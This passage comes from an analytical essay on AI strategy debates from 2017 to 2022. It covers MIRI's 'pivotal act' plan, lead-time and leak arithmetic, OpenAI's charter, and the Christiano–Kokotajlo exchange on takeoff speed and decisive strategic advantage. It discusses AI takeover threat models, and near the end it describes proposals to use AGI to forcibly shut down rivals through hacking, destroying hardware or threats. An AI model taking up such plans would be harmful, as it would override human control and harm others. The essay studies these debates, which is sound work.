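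Merging with a rival would add resources and remove a competitor, but it has the same drawback. Yudkowsky pointed out that the combined project has the lower of the two projects' standards. If one project has thoroughly screened everyone and the other has only had its people sign nondisclosure agreements, the merged project includes unscreened people.

Yudkowsky's security standard called for employee screening like that for a government clearance, guards, and a server room with no outside connection. The project was not to run its AGI on a commercial cloud service such as Amazon's. Even these measures would protect it only from theft that a major government could carry out routinely and unnoticed, and a government that knew a private group had a working AGI would have strong reason to make an unusual effort. Yudkowsky listed military-grade security as "excellent", but feared that trying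 to get it would do more harm than good, because any organization that could provide it would be one he did not trust to control the AI. The plan therefore left the project open to the most capable thieves, and he did not propose a way around this.

### The dangerous year and the effect of a leak

Yudkowsky set such high standards for closure and security because, in his main scenario, the leading project unavoidably spends at least a year late in development with a system that it can't yet align well enough for even a minimal pivotal act. During that time, the same system could already destroy the world if someone removed the safety measures, changed the design to favor capability over transparency, and ran it at full power.

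During this year, a careful team's system gets its power from its underlying code, and restraints keep it comparatively harmless. Anyone who copies the code gets that power and can remove the restraints. The careful team may need months to make its system work safely, while the thief only has to make it work. Yudkowsky considered three kinds of leak.

If the code gets out to the public, he thought, catastrophe follows automatically, because somebody will run it without restraints.

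He thought catastrophe very likely if the system reached several intelligence agencies or commercial spies. The leaders of at least one government would fail to work out for themselves why alignment matters, and each government would fear what the others might do with their copies. Even a government that understood the danger might run the system for fear that a less careful one would do so first.

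If only the key ideas and design lessons get out, outsiders still have to build the system. Yudkowsky guessed that, with about a tenth of the labor and in less time, they could then build an AGI that nobody can align. A team of constant size would do a tenth of five years' labor in six months. He gave no calculation, and a real figure would depend on the rival's hardware and on how much of the skill its staff could learn from documents. His conclusion holds for any large reduction in labor, because a rival could then start late and still finish during the dangerous year.

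### When the act has to be finished

Neither document contains a formula for the plan's timing, but one can reconstruct it from the conditions above. Count months from the point at which the leader's system becomes dangerous. The earlier condition, that alignment time *A* plus the time for the act *P* must be shorter than the lead *L*, covers only rivals who do their own work. If the project's secrets leak in month *m* and the recipients need *R* months to turn them into a working system, a second deadline falls in month *m* + *R*. The act has to beat both:

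*A* + *P* < *L* and *A* + *P* < *m* + *R*.

If alignment takes 12 months, the shortest period Yudkowsky expected, and the pivotal act takes another 3 months, the leading project finishes in month 15. The 3 months are an assumption for this example.

| Situation | First dangerous rival | Result for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 24-month lead, no leak | Month 24 | 9 months to spare |
| 12-month lead, no leak | Month 12 | 3 months too late |
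| 24-month lead, leak in month 4, 6-month rebuild | Month 10 | 5 months too late |

A 12-month lead covers the alignment work but leaves no time for the act, which is probably why a project with a one-year lead counted only as "improving". With a 24-month lead and no leak, alignment could run 50% over schedule and the project would still have 3 months left. If alignment took twice as long as planned, the project would miss the deadline by 3 months. Large software projects often overrun by more than that, so even a project that met the "adequate" standard would need fairly good luck.

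In the case with the leak, the rival has a dangerous system two months before the leader finishes aligning its own. The leader's 24-month lead no longer matters, because the rival did not need to repeat the leader's research. If a rival needs six months to rebuild the system from leaked secrets, the project must keep those secrets until after month 9. If thieves can take the code itself and run it almost at once, *R* is close to zero and the project must protect the code for the full 15 months. Secrecy before the dangerous period also matters, because early leaks shorten *L*.

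The 12-month figure also assumes that the project chose a suitable kind of AI long before. If it didn't, and aligning the system afterward takes three years, then *A* + *P* is 39 months. Neither lead in the table is close to that long. MIRI therefore considered step 8 critical.

Under this condition, the plan fails once anyone else has a dangerous system, even though that rival might notice the danger and wait. Yudkowsky would not rely on a rival's restraint, for much the same reasons that he expected governments to misuse stolen code. The formula also leaves out uncertainty about its quantities. A real project could only estimate how far behind its rivals were, particularly if they were keeping secrets of their own, and it might not learn of a theft until someone used what they had stolen.

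### Why the number of rivals matters

The leader's deadline depends on its closest rival, which may be close even if a typical rival is far behind. Suppose there are *n* rivals, each independently equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 24 months behind the leader. Their lags divide the 24 months into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the shortest lag averages 24/(*n* + 1) months. The chance that every rival is more than 15 months behind is (9/24)ⁿ.

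| Rivals | Average lag of the closest | Chance that all are more than 15 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 38% |
| 2 | 8 months | 14% |
| 3 | 6 months | 5% |
| 5 | 4 months | 0.7% |

The leader in the example has a better than one-in-three chance of having enough time if it has one rival, but less than a one-in-a-hundred chance if it has five, even though the average rival is still a year behind. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader's margin similarly shrank as more teams joined.

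Real lags are not independent, because AI developers buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, and so tend to progress at similar rates. If five rivals always had exactly the same lag, they would count as one, and the leader's average lead would go back up to 12 months. Any real group falls somewhere between full independence and identical lags. The actual gaps between leading developers have to be measured, and the record for 2023–2026 is much fuller than anything available in 2017. Even with identical lags, several rivals are more dangerous than one, because any of them might be careless and stolen code could reach any of them.

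### One veto afterward

After a successful act, the project could not simply switch its AI off and return control to everyone else. Yudkowsky expected the first task-directed AGI to be far weaker than a true superintelligence, because its makers would have given up a lot of capability for transparency. It could not defend itself or anybody else against a superintelligence, so the only protection would be to make sure that nobody built one. Its operators would also need to supervise it constantly, because they would barely be able to keep it from creating something dangerous.

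The leading project could not let other groups have AGI for medicine or engineering with only loose supervision, because any of them might remove a few safeguards and create an unrestricted superintelligence. It would have to monitor them so closely that doing the work on its own system would be simpler and safer. Yudkowsky concluded that whoever controlled the first AGI would have a veto over every use of AI for superhuman science and engineering. He thought some central veto would remain even if other groups could have AGI under tight supervision.

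The project's leaders could also veto decisions that MIRI hoped to leave for the stable period, such as whether to run human minds as software, enhance human intelligence, or build a better AI that could carry out coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky imagined a future in which 99.9% of thinking beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth once decided that minds running as software were not people. He thought this could plausibly be much worse than human extinction.

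This is why he required a commitment to the common good as well as technical skill, and why meeting the timing condition would not be enough. A project that finished its act in month 15 would have to remain secure and well-intentioned for the whole stable period, possibly many years. The appeal describes that period as a chance for humanity to think without pressure, but in Yudkowsky's account a small group would have the power to stop humanity from acting on its conclusions. His remedy was to choose the group carefully. He proposed no outside check on the group, and he rejected the usual one, a democratic vote, by arguing that it could also deny rights to most future minds. His case for a single veto assumes that the first AGI would be weak, so it would be less convincing if a project could build an aligned system strong enough to protect a world with many AIs.

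### Which projects qualified

No project met these conditions, according to both documents. MIRI's appeal mentions various ways a project could reach the threshold, but Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that an AI researcher who wanted to serve the common good had "literally zero projects they can join", and that none was close to being joinable.

He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate on resources because it had many excellent people and tools it had not shared. He guessed that it might be possible to save the Earth if DeepMind also kept its work within a closed group, protected that work properly, put the group under trustworthy command and somehow acquired an alignment mindset. He placed OpenAI further behind on several conditions, though he considered its safety research significantly better. If he had a lot of money and wanted to get something useful out of OpenAI, he would start a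 separate organization with whichever of its researchers could pass screening. This would avoid the problem with mergers because the new organization would not take on OpenAI's standards.

Yudkowsky blamed OpenAI's founding for much of the trouble. As he understood it, Hassabis had been deliberately trying to build an adequate resource advantage until Elon Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race". Musk apparently wanted to publish even superhumanly capable AI. In *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky warned that if Musk could sway a majority of OpenAI's board, the company did not meet even the token standard for trustworthy command. Musk left the board in February 2018.

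*Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on Hassabis and DeepMind, supports part of this account. Hassabis hoped to manage the risks by bringing the best AI developers together in one team, which people sometimes compared to a Manhattan Project. He had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, another early backer of OpenAI, to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. He was angry that they listened to its plans and then helped start a competitor.

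The founding of OpenAI did add a well-funded rival and make it harder to have a single team, but it is less clear that it started the openness. The large technology companies were already publishing their research. DeepMind, the leading candidate for a secret project, was publishing too, and Yudkowsky himself wanted somebody to persuade Hassabis to close more of its research.

Yudkowsky also described a more ambitious arrangement that he labeled "unrealistic", in which a single worldwide project had far more computing power and talent than anyone else, had some means of preventing competition, and could spend ten extra years on alignment. He advised against trying to create it because he expected the attempt to produce only a more dangerous competitor under leaders he did not trust. The most ambitious arrangement he took seriously was one widely respected project that good researchers chose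 to join and that others thought it unwise to compete with.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter with a promise that fitted this description. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development might become a race without time for safety. If a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the terms case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real intelligence* (2018) treated the charter mainly as an announcement that the company wanted to build AGI.

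OpenAI's two years are the time before the other project reaches AGI, while Yudkowsky's are how far ahead that project is. But if OpenAI kept its promise, it would drop out of the race before the leader's dangerous year began, and the leader could use OpenAI's staff and computers.

How much this would help depends on who else is in the race. If OpenAI were the only rival, its withdrawal would remove the deadline, apart from the risk of leaks. If OpenAI were one of five rivals, its withdrawal would raise the closest rival's average lag only from 4 months to 4.8, under the same assumptions as before. So the plan needed nearly every strong competitor to make the same promise and keep it.

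The clause also conflicts with closure. A project that followed Yudkowsky's advice would hide how near it was to AGI, so OpenAI could not tell that the project had a better-than-even chance of success. The leader would have to reveal its position to a competitor and trust that competitor to stop. If OpenAI's staff joined the project in large numbers, they would also bring OpenAI's habits. According to the charter, OpenAI was publishing most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in the future.

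OpenAI left itself broad discretion. It would decide whether another project was careful enough and shared its values, and the trigger it gave was only an example. But it repeated the commitment when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, telling investors that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if they received less money or none. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause again as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

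The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's more recent statements have a different emphasis. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat the promise to stop competing. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before it goes further, and he writes that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued on commercial grounds that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. On that argument, a project without competitors is a danger in itself, whereas Yudkowsky had rated it "excellent".

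## 2018–2020: whether gradual progress would leave one project ahead

MIRI's plan required one project to have a lead, and a fast takeoff would most reliably produce one. In February 2018, Paul Christiano published an essay arguing against expecting a fast takeoff. He thought AI would improve gradually, so that many people would be using somewhat weaker systems before anyone had a very powerful one.

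### Weaker AI comes first

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even his "slow" takeoff would be very fast. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests that a smooth takeoff would, if anything, take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

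He argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build, so somebody will normally build it first, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He expected AI that could raise growth to 50% a year to come before AI that could raise it to 100%, probably by some years.

If progress is gradual, a leading project would face much stronger competitors than it would have faced in 2018. Christiano thought that even the AI that comes just before AGI would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it appeared in 2018. But he expected that by the time anyone could build it, others would have AI nearly as good.

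Christiano considered several reasons why AI might jump ahead anyway, and thought the best was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet humans are far better at technology. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, whereas AI developers will try to make every version as useful as they can. He similarly argued that before an AI can improve itself quickly, a cruder one will do so slowly. Nuclear weapons were the biggest exception he saw to the historical pattern of gradual progress. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

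Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that an AI with 95% of a later system's technology might have far less than 95% of its effects. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but cannot build a spaceship that gets even a tenth of the way to the Moon. An AI that could almost carry out a pivotal act would not save anyone, so its operators would keep quiet about it and wait for a better one. He expected regulation and reluctance to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, and world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended.

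This is a fair objection to Christiano's second premise, but such a threshold doesn't give the leader more time. If the runner-up is two months behind, it crosses the same threshold two months later.

It may also be hard to tell from outside which kind of takeoff is happening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that Bostrom defined takeoff by what AI can do and Christiano by what happens to the economy, and that the two can diverge if AI companies make rapid gains in their laboratories before deploying anything. This is more likely now that AI does part of the research on AI. If it happened, smooth economic growth would be poor evidence that the leader's rivals were keeping up.

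### Kokotajlo's reply: a short lead might be enough

By 2019, people often cited Christiano for the view that no single AI project could dominate. His slogan was that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the slogan but argued for at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

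He worried about an unaligned AI in the leading project, and did not expect a human group to use that ability for conquest. He also thought a project with an aligned AI might use its power to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects, which would be a pivotal act, though he did not call it one.

Kokotajlo argued from military history. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo imagined rating countries the same way, against countries from other periods as well as their contemporaries. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would rate about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and planes would be limited only by their ammunition in a dogfight against planes thirty years older. He concluded that several times in the last 300 years, the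 strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years before.

If progress is 10 times as fast as in the industrial era, three years bring as much change as thirty years did then. At 100 times the speed, the same change takes 0.3 years (less than four months). By this argument, a project with a lead of 0.3 to 3 years, depending on the speed, should be able to dominate.

One reader objected to the comparison because Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910, since neither German reserves nor the industry of the time could have supplied them. The same reader pointed to the American invasion of Afghanistan, where a large advantage in weapons did not prevent a political defeat. Another noted that the thirty-year figure comes from great powers, whose economies start out fairly close in size to the world economy. A project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000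 of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. Kokotajlo answered with the example of Cortés in Mexico.

### How a project might hoard its way ahead

Even if a three-year lead would be decisive, a project would still have to gain one. Kokotajlo used a toy model to show that it wouldn't need to innovate faster than everyone else combined to do so, contrary to the usual objection. In the model, each project discovers innovations at some rate and chooses whether to publish them or keep them private. It can use its own private innovations and everything that any project has published.

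Suppose the leading project discovers 12 ideas a month and keeps them secret, the runner-up does the same with 10, and everyone else publishes a total of 200 a month. After a year, the leader can use 2,544 ideas and the runner-up 2,520. The leader has made only a small fraction of the world's discoveries, but it can use more of them than anyone else, and its lead grows by 24 ideas a year. If projects also innovate faster when they have more ideas, the lead grows faster still.

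The model requires the leader to keep its secrets and pay its bills without selling them. Kokotajlo made an assumption about each.

He assumed that even if research became 10 to 100 times as fast, leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more common, because the people and institutions would be much the same. So a company would need to keep its secrets for only a few months or years. Britain, by contrast, had tried for decades to keep its early industrial technology at home, and smugglers got the blueprints out. Even when spies succeed, their employers need time to use what they learn. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. One reader thought 0.3 years might be too short for a thief to learn to use stolen code as well as its makers could, but another expected AI to speed up that learning too.

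Kokotajlo said he was not confident about leaks. Later evidence gives his doubt some support. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third of five security levels, and that only the fifth would protect them against a well-equipped government's most determined efforts.

He assumed a project could afford to go about five years without selling its best technology. DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

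Christiano thought the weak point was the assumption that a project could keep its technology to itself and stay ahead. Companies license their technology to pay for more research. A project that refuses to sell has less money than its ordinary competitors, so it can buy less computing power and falls further behind. Existing AI companies could be secretive because what they withheld was not yet worth much. Once AI is driving rapid growth, a secretive project gives up far more income, and its backers become poorer relative to people who invest in the boom. For example, if spending on AI doubles every year, a project with a fixed budget has an eighth of its original share after three years.

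Kokotajlo largely accepted this, but he and others suggested two ways around it.

- Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that a company can sell what its AI does without revealing how it works. Google already sold access to its search engine in this way.
- A government could tax the booming AI industry and spend the proceeds on a secret project, whose budget would then grow as fast as the industry did.

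Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. This is awkward for MIRI's version of the plan, because Yudkowsky did not trust the kind of organization that Christiano thought could get far enough ahead.

Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed about coalitions. If the other projects shared their work only with each other, the leader would lose the public innovations it depends on. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to form and even harder to keep secure, since a large group has many members who might leak. If one succeeded, he would count it as another project that might dominate. Christiano expected the coalition to resemble the existing world economy, in which most people already trade with one another. Much of the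 disagreement was about whether AI progress depends on a few brilliant people talking to each other, as Kokotajlo believed, or on large amounts of computing power, energy and data.

### Kokotajlo finds his own mistake

Kokotajlo promised a better version of the argument, but while working on it he found that an important step was wrong. He explained the error in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) and recommended leaving the original essay out of a collection of the best posts of 2019.

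He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that leads of that length were fairly common in technology. The faulty step in his argument was the claim that a project had a good chance of keeping its lead for several years. He had expected the lead to grow on balance. Factors such as lost income and spying might shorten it, but a leader could also hoard ideas, lobby for rules that hold back competitors, attract the best staff and investors, and learn from having more users.

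Kokotajlo had overlooked that a lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose a project gains 100 ideas a year and is three years, or 300 ideas, ahead. If general progress becomes 10 times as fast, its rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can gain those 300 in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader now has to be 3,000 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo had used the speed-up to reduce the lead a project needs from thirty years to three, without also reducing the lead the project has.

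The hoarding example contains the same mistake. The runner-up gains 210 ideas a month, so it needs only three and a half days to match the leader's current total, even though the leader's 24 extra ideas look like a growing advantage.

In his corrected model, Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one enters three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still reaches each point three seconds after the first. Similarly, if every project hoards all its ideas, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but stays equally far ahead in time.

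In reality, a project gets many of its ideas from other people. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

A formula shows how much the result depends on those percentages. Let *f* be the share of the leader's new ideas that it discovers itself, and let progress become *k* times as fast. Public ideas add the same amount to both projects' totals, so only private discoveries widen the gap. If the projects are equally efficient, and each one's progress is proportional to the ideas it can use, then the gap in ideas grows by a factor of about *k*ᶠ. The gap in time changes by a factor of *k*ᶠ⁻¹, so it shrinks unless the leader makes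 all its own discoveries.

The table applies this to a project with an initial three-year lead, showing what that lead is worth after the speed-up in years of progress at the original pace. Kokotajlo's standard for a decisive advantage is 30 such years.

| Share of new ideas the leader discovers itself | Progress 10 times as fast | Progress 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 years | 4.8 years |
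| 30% | 6 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 9.5 years | 30 years |
| 100% | 30 years | 300 years |

The original argument rested implicitly on the bottom row. With Kokotajlo's 10%, a three-year lead is worth only slightly more than before, and it shrinks to four and a half months of calendar time at the lower speed and 17 days at the higher one. He wrote that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning one into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

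His 2019 essay also described how the leading companies might "go quiet" as progress speeds up. In this scenario, the first company is a year ahead of the second until spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. With the correction, the result is much worse for the leader. If it makes 10% of its own discoveries and progress becomes 100 times as fast, its one-year lead shrinks to about six days, worth 1.6 years at the old pace, or to three days if leaks then halve it.

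Kokotajlo concluded that, to the extent that progress is spread among many projects, a strong force automatically works against any one of them dominating. A reader told him that the correction changed only minor points in the essay, since one project could still win. Kokotajlo agreed that one could, but said the argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion.

He allowed for exceptions, and thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. This looks optimistic given the table, but a project that does 30% of the world's research may account for more than 30% of the discoveries it can use. If everyone else publishes only half of what they find, the project's own work makes up 46% of those discoveries, which is nearly enough at the higher speed. Secrecy among the leader's rivals can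 therefore help the leader, because it also keeps the rivals from using one another's ideas.

He was also puzzled that history contains so many sudden takeovers if leads are this fragile. He still thought one party was more likely to dominate than in earlier periods of rapid change, because leaks would probably not speed up as much as the technology. But he was no longer sure that this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

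### Months of lead and months of work

Kokotajlo's mistake is easy to make because people usually state leads in months. A lead in months is the time the runner-up needs to reach the leader's present position, whereas a lead in capability is how much more the leader can do today. When progress is faster, the same lead in months is a larger lead in capability, so even a short lead can look promising. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the argument that during a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

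A large difference in capability may not be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* argues that very advanced AI could defeat opponents who have today's systems without giving a decisive advantage over opponents whose AI is only slightly behind. Robotics has also progressed comparatively slowly, so even a much better AI might not be able to produce weapons quickly enough to exploit its lead.

A pivotal act requires both kinds of lead. The earlier condition, *A* + *P* < *L*, covers only calendar time. With the same 12 months of alignment work and 3 months for the act, a project three years ahead has 21 months to spare. If progress then becomes 10 times as fast and the project relies on public research for 90% of its ideas, its lead falls to four and a half months, which is less than the 15 months it needs.

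The project could recover if its own work sped up too. At 10 times the speed, fifteen months of work would take six weeks. But much of a careful project's extra work has to wait for people, and the pivotal act may involve factories or governments. If only half the work sped up, it would still take more than eight months. A faster takeoff therefore favors a careful project only if safety work speeds up about as much as everything else, or if the leader makes most of its own discoveries.

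In 2018, one of Christiano's readers suggested that people separate the questions of how much of a lead a project needs and how long it has to solve alignment, both in calendar time and in doublings of the economy. Someone could expect the world to change very quickly and still think there was plenty of time for alignment, if the work was easy enough relative to other progress. Christiano agreed with separating the questions.

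### Which routes need a lead at all

In 2019, Wei Dai compared five "success stories", or ways in which AI safety might work out. One was the sovereign AI that MIRI had originally hoped to build. Another was a "pivotal tool", an AI that carries out a pivotal act and then waits for instructions. Both required a large advantage in capability over competing AIs, while the other three required little or none.

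- A *corrigible contender* is an AI that acts on its users' wishes and competes successfully with other AIs, including unaligned ones. It needs no lead, but it can't afford safety measures that make it much weaker than its competitors.
- An *interim quality-of-life improver* is a limited AI that cures diseases and solves similar problems while the major powers hold back more dangerous systems. It can be well behind the state of the art, but only because it assumes strong global coordination.
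- A *research assistant* helps a project with a small lead to build a larger one, and so prepares the way for one of the other routes.

The advantages of a pivotal tool in this comparison are that it needs little autonomy, can give up some capability for safety, and doesn't depend on governments agreeing beforehand. But it relies heavily on its operators' good judgment, and it can sacrifice performance only because its builders have a lead. Without that lead, they face the same pressure to cut corners as the builders of a contender, and their AI is designed for one task rather than for competing.

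A reader of Christiano's essay noted that in a fast takeoff, a friendly AI might only have to outdo human opponents, while in a slow one it would have to compete with other superintelligences. Christiano replied that neither case was strictly easier, since some plans work only if takeoff is fast and others only if it is slow. He warned against collecting plans that each work in one simple scenario, because the real world would probably be messier than any of those scenarios.

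When progress is gradual, using an AI research assistant is the most likely way for a project to still get a pivotal tool. If the project keeps the assistant to itself, it makes more of its own discoveries and moves down the rows of the table. If its rivals have assistants that are nearly as good, the whole field speeds up, and the leader at best keeps its existing lead in calendar time.

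## 2021–2022: a shorter window and objections to acting alone

In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Yudkowsky that the pivotal act could be to have an AI research assistant make progress on alignment faster than people can. MIRI published their written conversation later that year. Yudkowsky replied that this would be an exceptionally dangerous job to give an AI, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought an AI that only engineered microscopic machines would be less dangerous, though still lethal if anything went wrong. He argued that a project able to align a research assistant should first carry out a different pivotal act with a system that was easier to align.

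Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to manage either. MIRI had put everything into a set of research directions from 2017 and concluded in late 2020 that they were moving too slowly to offer significant hope. He spoke of "unlikely cases where we survive at all". He still thought a pivotal act was necessary, but he expected the leading project to have less time for it. In 2022, several people who shared much of his concern about AI argued that no single project should plan one.

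### Three months to two years

Yudkowsky told Ngo that once AGI could be built and scaled up to dangerous levels, only a very few actors would have it for the first three months to two years. This was his best case, in which people had already overcome many other social difficulties. During that period, the actors could all decide not to run their systems at full power, but later so many people would have the code that somebody would. The "first actor or actors" would therefore have to use their own AGI to prevent this before the code spread that widely.

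He gave no calculation for these figures and asked readers not to present anything in the conversation as his main argument, so the figures are best treated as a rough guess. The earlier example, with 12 months of alignment work and 3 months for the act, would fit into a two-year window but would overrun a three-month one by a year. In a three-month window, the act alone would take all the available time, so the project would need an aligned system on the day the window opened.

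In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. If the five arrive independently and at random during those two years, the first of them arrives after four months on average. If the number of capable actors instead grows at a steady percentage rate from one to six, the second arrives after about nine months. In either case, another actor probably becomes capable before the leader has completed a pivotal act.

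This is not fatal to the plan, because Yudkowsky's phrase was "few or one", which allows more than one project to have AGI. A second project that reaches AGI and waits does no harm. In the condition *A* + *P* < *L*, *L* should therefore be the lead over the first builder who would set off a dangerous system, who may not be the nearest rival.

How much this helps depends on how many rivals there are and how reliable they are. The table shows the chance that all of them hold back, if each decides independently.

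| Rivals with AGI | Each has an 80% chance of holding back | Each has a 95% chance of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

With one or two careful rivals, the leader may well get more time than its lead suggests. But if there are ten rivals, each independently 95% likely to wait, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one doesn't. Yudkowsky did not assume rivals would be that reliable. He observed that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety were running some of the large, well-equipped laboratories, and he gave Facebook AI Research as an example. In most of his illustrations, Facebook AI Research destroys the world six months after a more careful laboratory has declined to.

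### What "melt all GPUs" measures

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating microscopic machines that could work in the open air, and to use them only to melt all the world's GPUs. He meant it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and he told Ngo that he didn't plan to do it. The machines would have to find chips all over a complicated world, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He had an easier act in mind but did not name it. Like melting GPUs, it was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that can get a hearing in politics. He used the GPU example because he could tell anyone who was outraged that he wasn't proposing it.

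In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls melting all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act requires. If it weren't an overestimate, he reasons, it would be the smallest act that works, and so the one to choose. He also tested other people's alignment proposals by asking how they would help align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. Often it became clear that a proposal covered only systems too weak to do this, or that a system strong enough would not be easy to align.

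In a 2022 forum discussion, readers pointed out that literally melting the GPUs would not be enough, because factories would make new ones. One reader added that every government on Earth would regard the project as an enemy, so its AI would need to be capable of defeating all their armed forces, and that its staff would then have to govern the world or persuade existing governments to go along. An AI that could do all of this safely seemed hardly easier to build than a fully friendly one. This counts heavily against the plan, since the attraction of a minimal aligned AGI was that it would be much easier to build. Replies suggested propaganda that governments wouldn't resent, or machines that keep destroying GPUs and are very hard to eradicate, but the person who made these suggestions did not think them realistic.

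Yudkowsky accepted that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes the work a project has to do beforehand and the work it has to do afterward to keep the situation stable. If so, three months is too short an estimate for *P*, because the project must keep holding its position after the GPUs are destroyed.

### Why restraint and weak systems were not enough

*AGI Ruin* argues in points 4 to 7 that a project can't avoid a pivotal act. It states this claim in point 6 and uses the other three points to rule out alternatives.

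Point 4 is the argument that joint restraint by the strongest actors only postpones the danger. Suppose that building AGI at first takes 10% of the world's computing power and that this share halves every year. An agreement among everyone who controls more than 1% then works for a little over three years. Extending it to everyone above 0.1% adds about three more years but requires far more signatories.

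Yudkowsky also wrote that humanity faces both a time limit and the need to succeed on the first critical try, and that either would be terrifying by itself. A few extra years would ease the time limit, so they would be worth having even by his own reasoning.

*AGI Ruin* got an unusually detailed response from researchers at DeepMind, which Yudkowsky had considered the obvious candidate for a leading project in 2017. In August 2022, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collected ratings and comments from eight of the company's alignment researchers, who spoke only for themselves. Point 4 was among the points they disagreed on most. One agreed that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but thought cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough, especially if AGI came soon. Another said extreme things can happen in world politics when circumstances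 are extreme.

Point 5 is the argument that a weak, safe system doesn't stop the next laboratory. Yudkowsky added that some harmless-sounding tasks require powerful and dangerous thinking. Some of the DeepMind researchers disagreed with point 5, because a fairly narrow AI might help people cooperate.

In point 7 he goes further and argues that no weak pivotal act exists. He reasons that people can't stop all dangerous AI projects today without a powerful AI, because other actors of about the same strength don't want to be stopped. A project would therefore need a system that can do things its builders could not have worked out themselves, and weakness would not make such a system safe. He gives the example of having GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released, post well-argued scientific explanations on Twitter. That might be fine, but it would not stop Facebook AI Research,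 and if it somehow did, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later.

In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky had described a case in which a weak system would be enough for a pivotal act. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, then a shallow AI that had memorized a huge number of proof patterns might be enough to save the world. He said that if an AI that only proved theorems could carry out a real pivotal act, building one would immediately become the obvious line of research.

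Several of the DeepMind researchers accepted point 7, provided a pivotal act means one sudden, powerful action or has to prevent every other AGI. The argument is persuasive for acts that have to overpower opponents. It is weaker for things people could already do but haven't chosen to, such as closing the largest data centers, because a weak AI might frighten people into doing them even though it couldn't force them.

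### Planning to attack one's rivals

The AI researcher Andrew Critch built his case on this possibility. His *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, posted in April 2022, is about projects that plan to use AGI to shut down all their competitors by force. Force here includes hacking competitors and deleting their data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them, and threatening them. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously favored something like this, and others whose jokes about it were hard to interpret.

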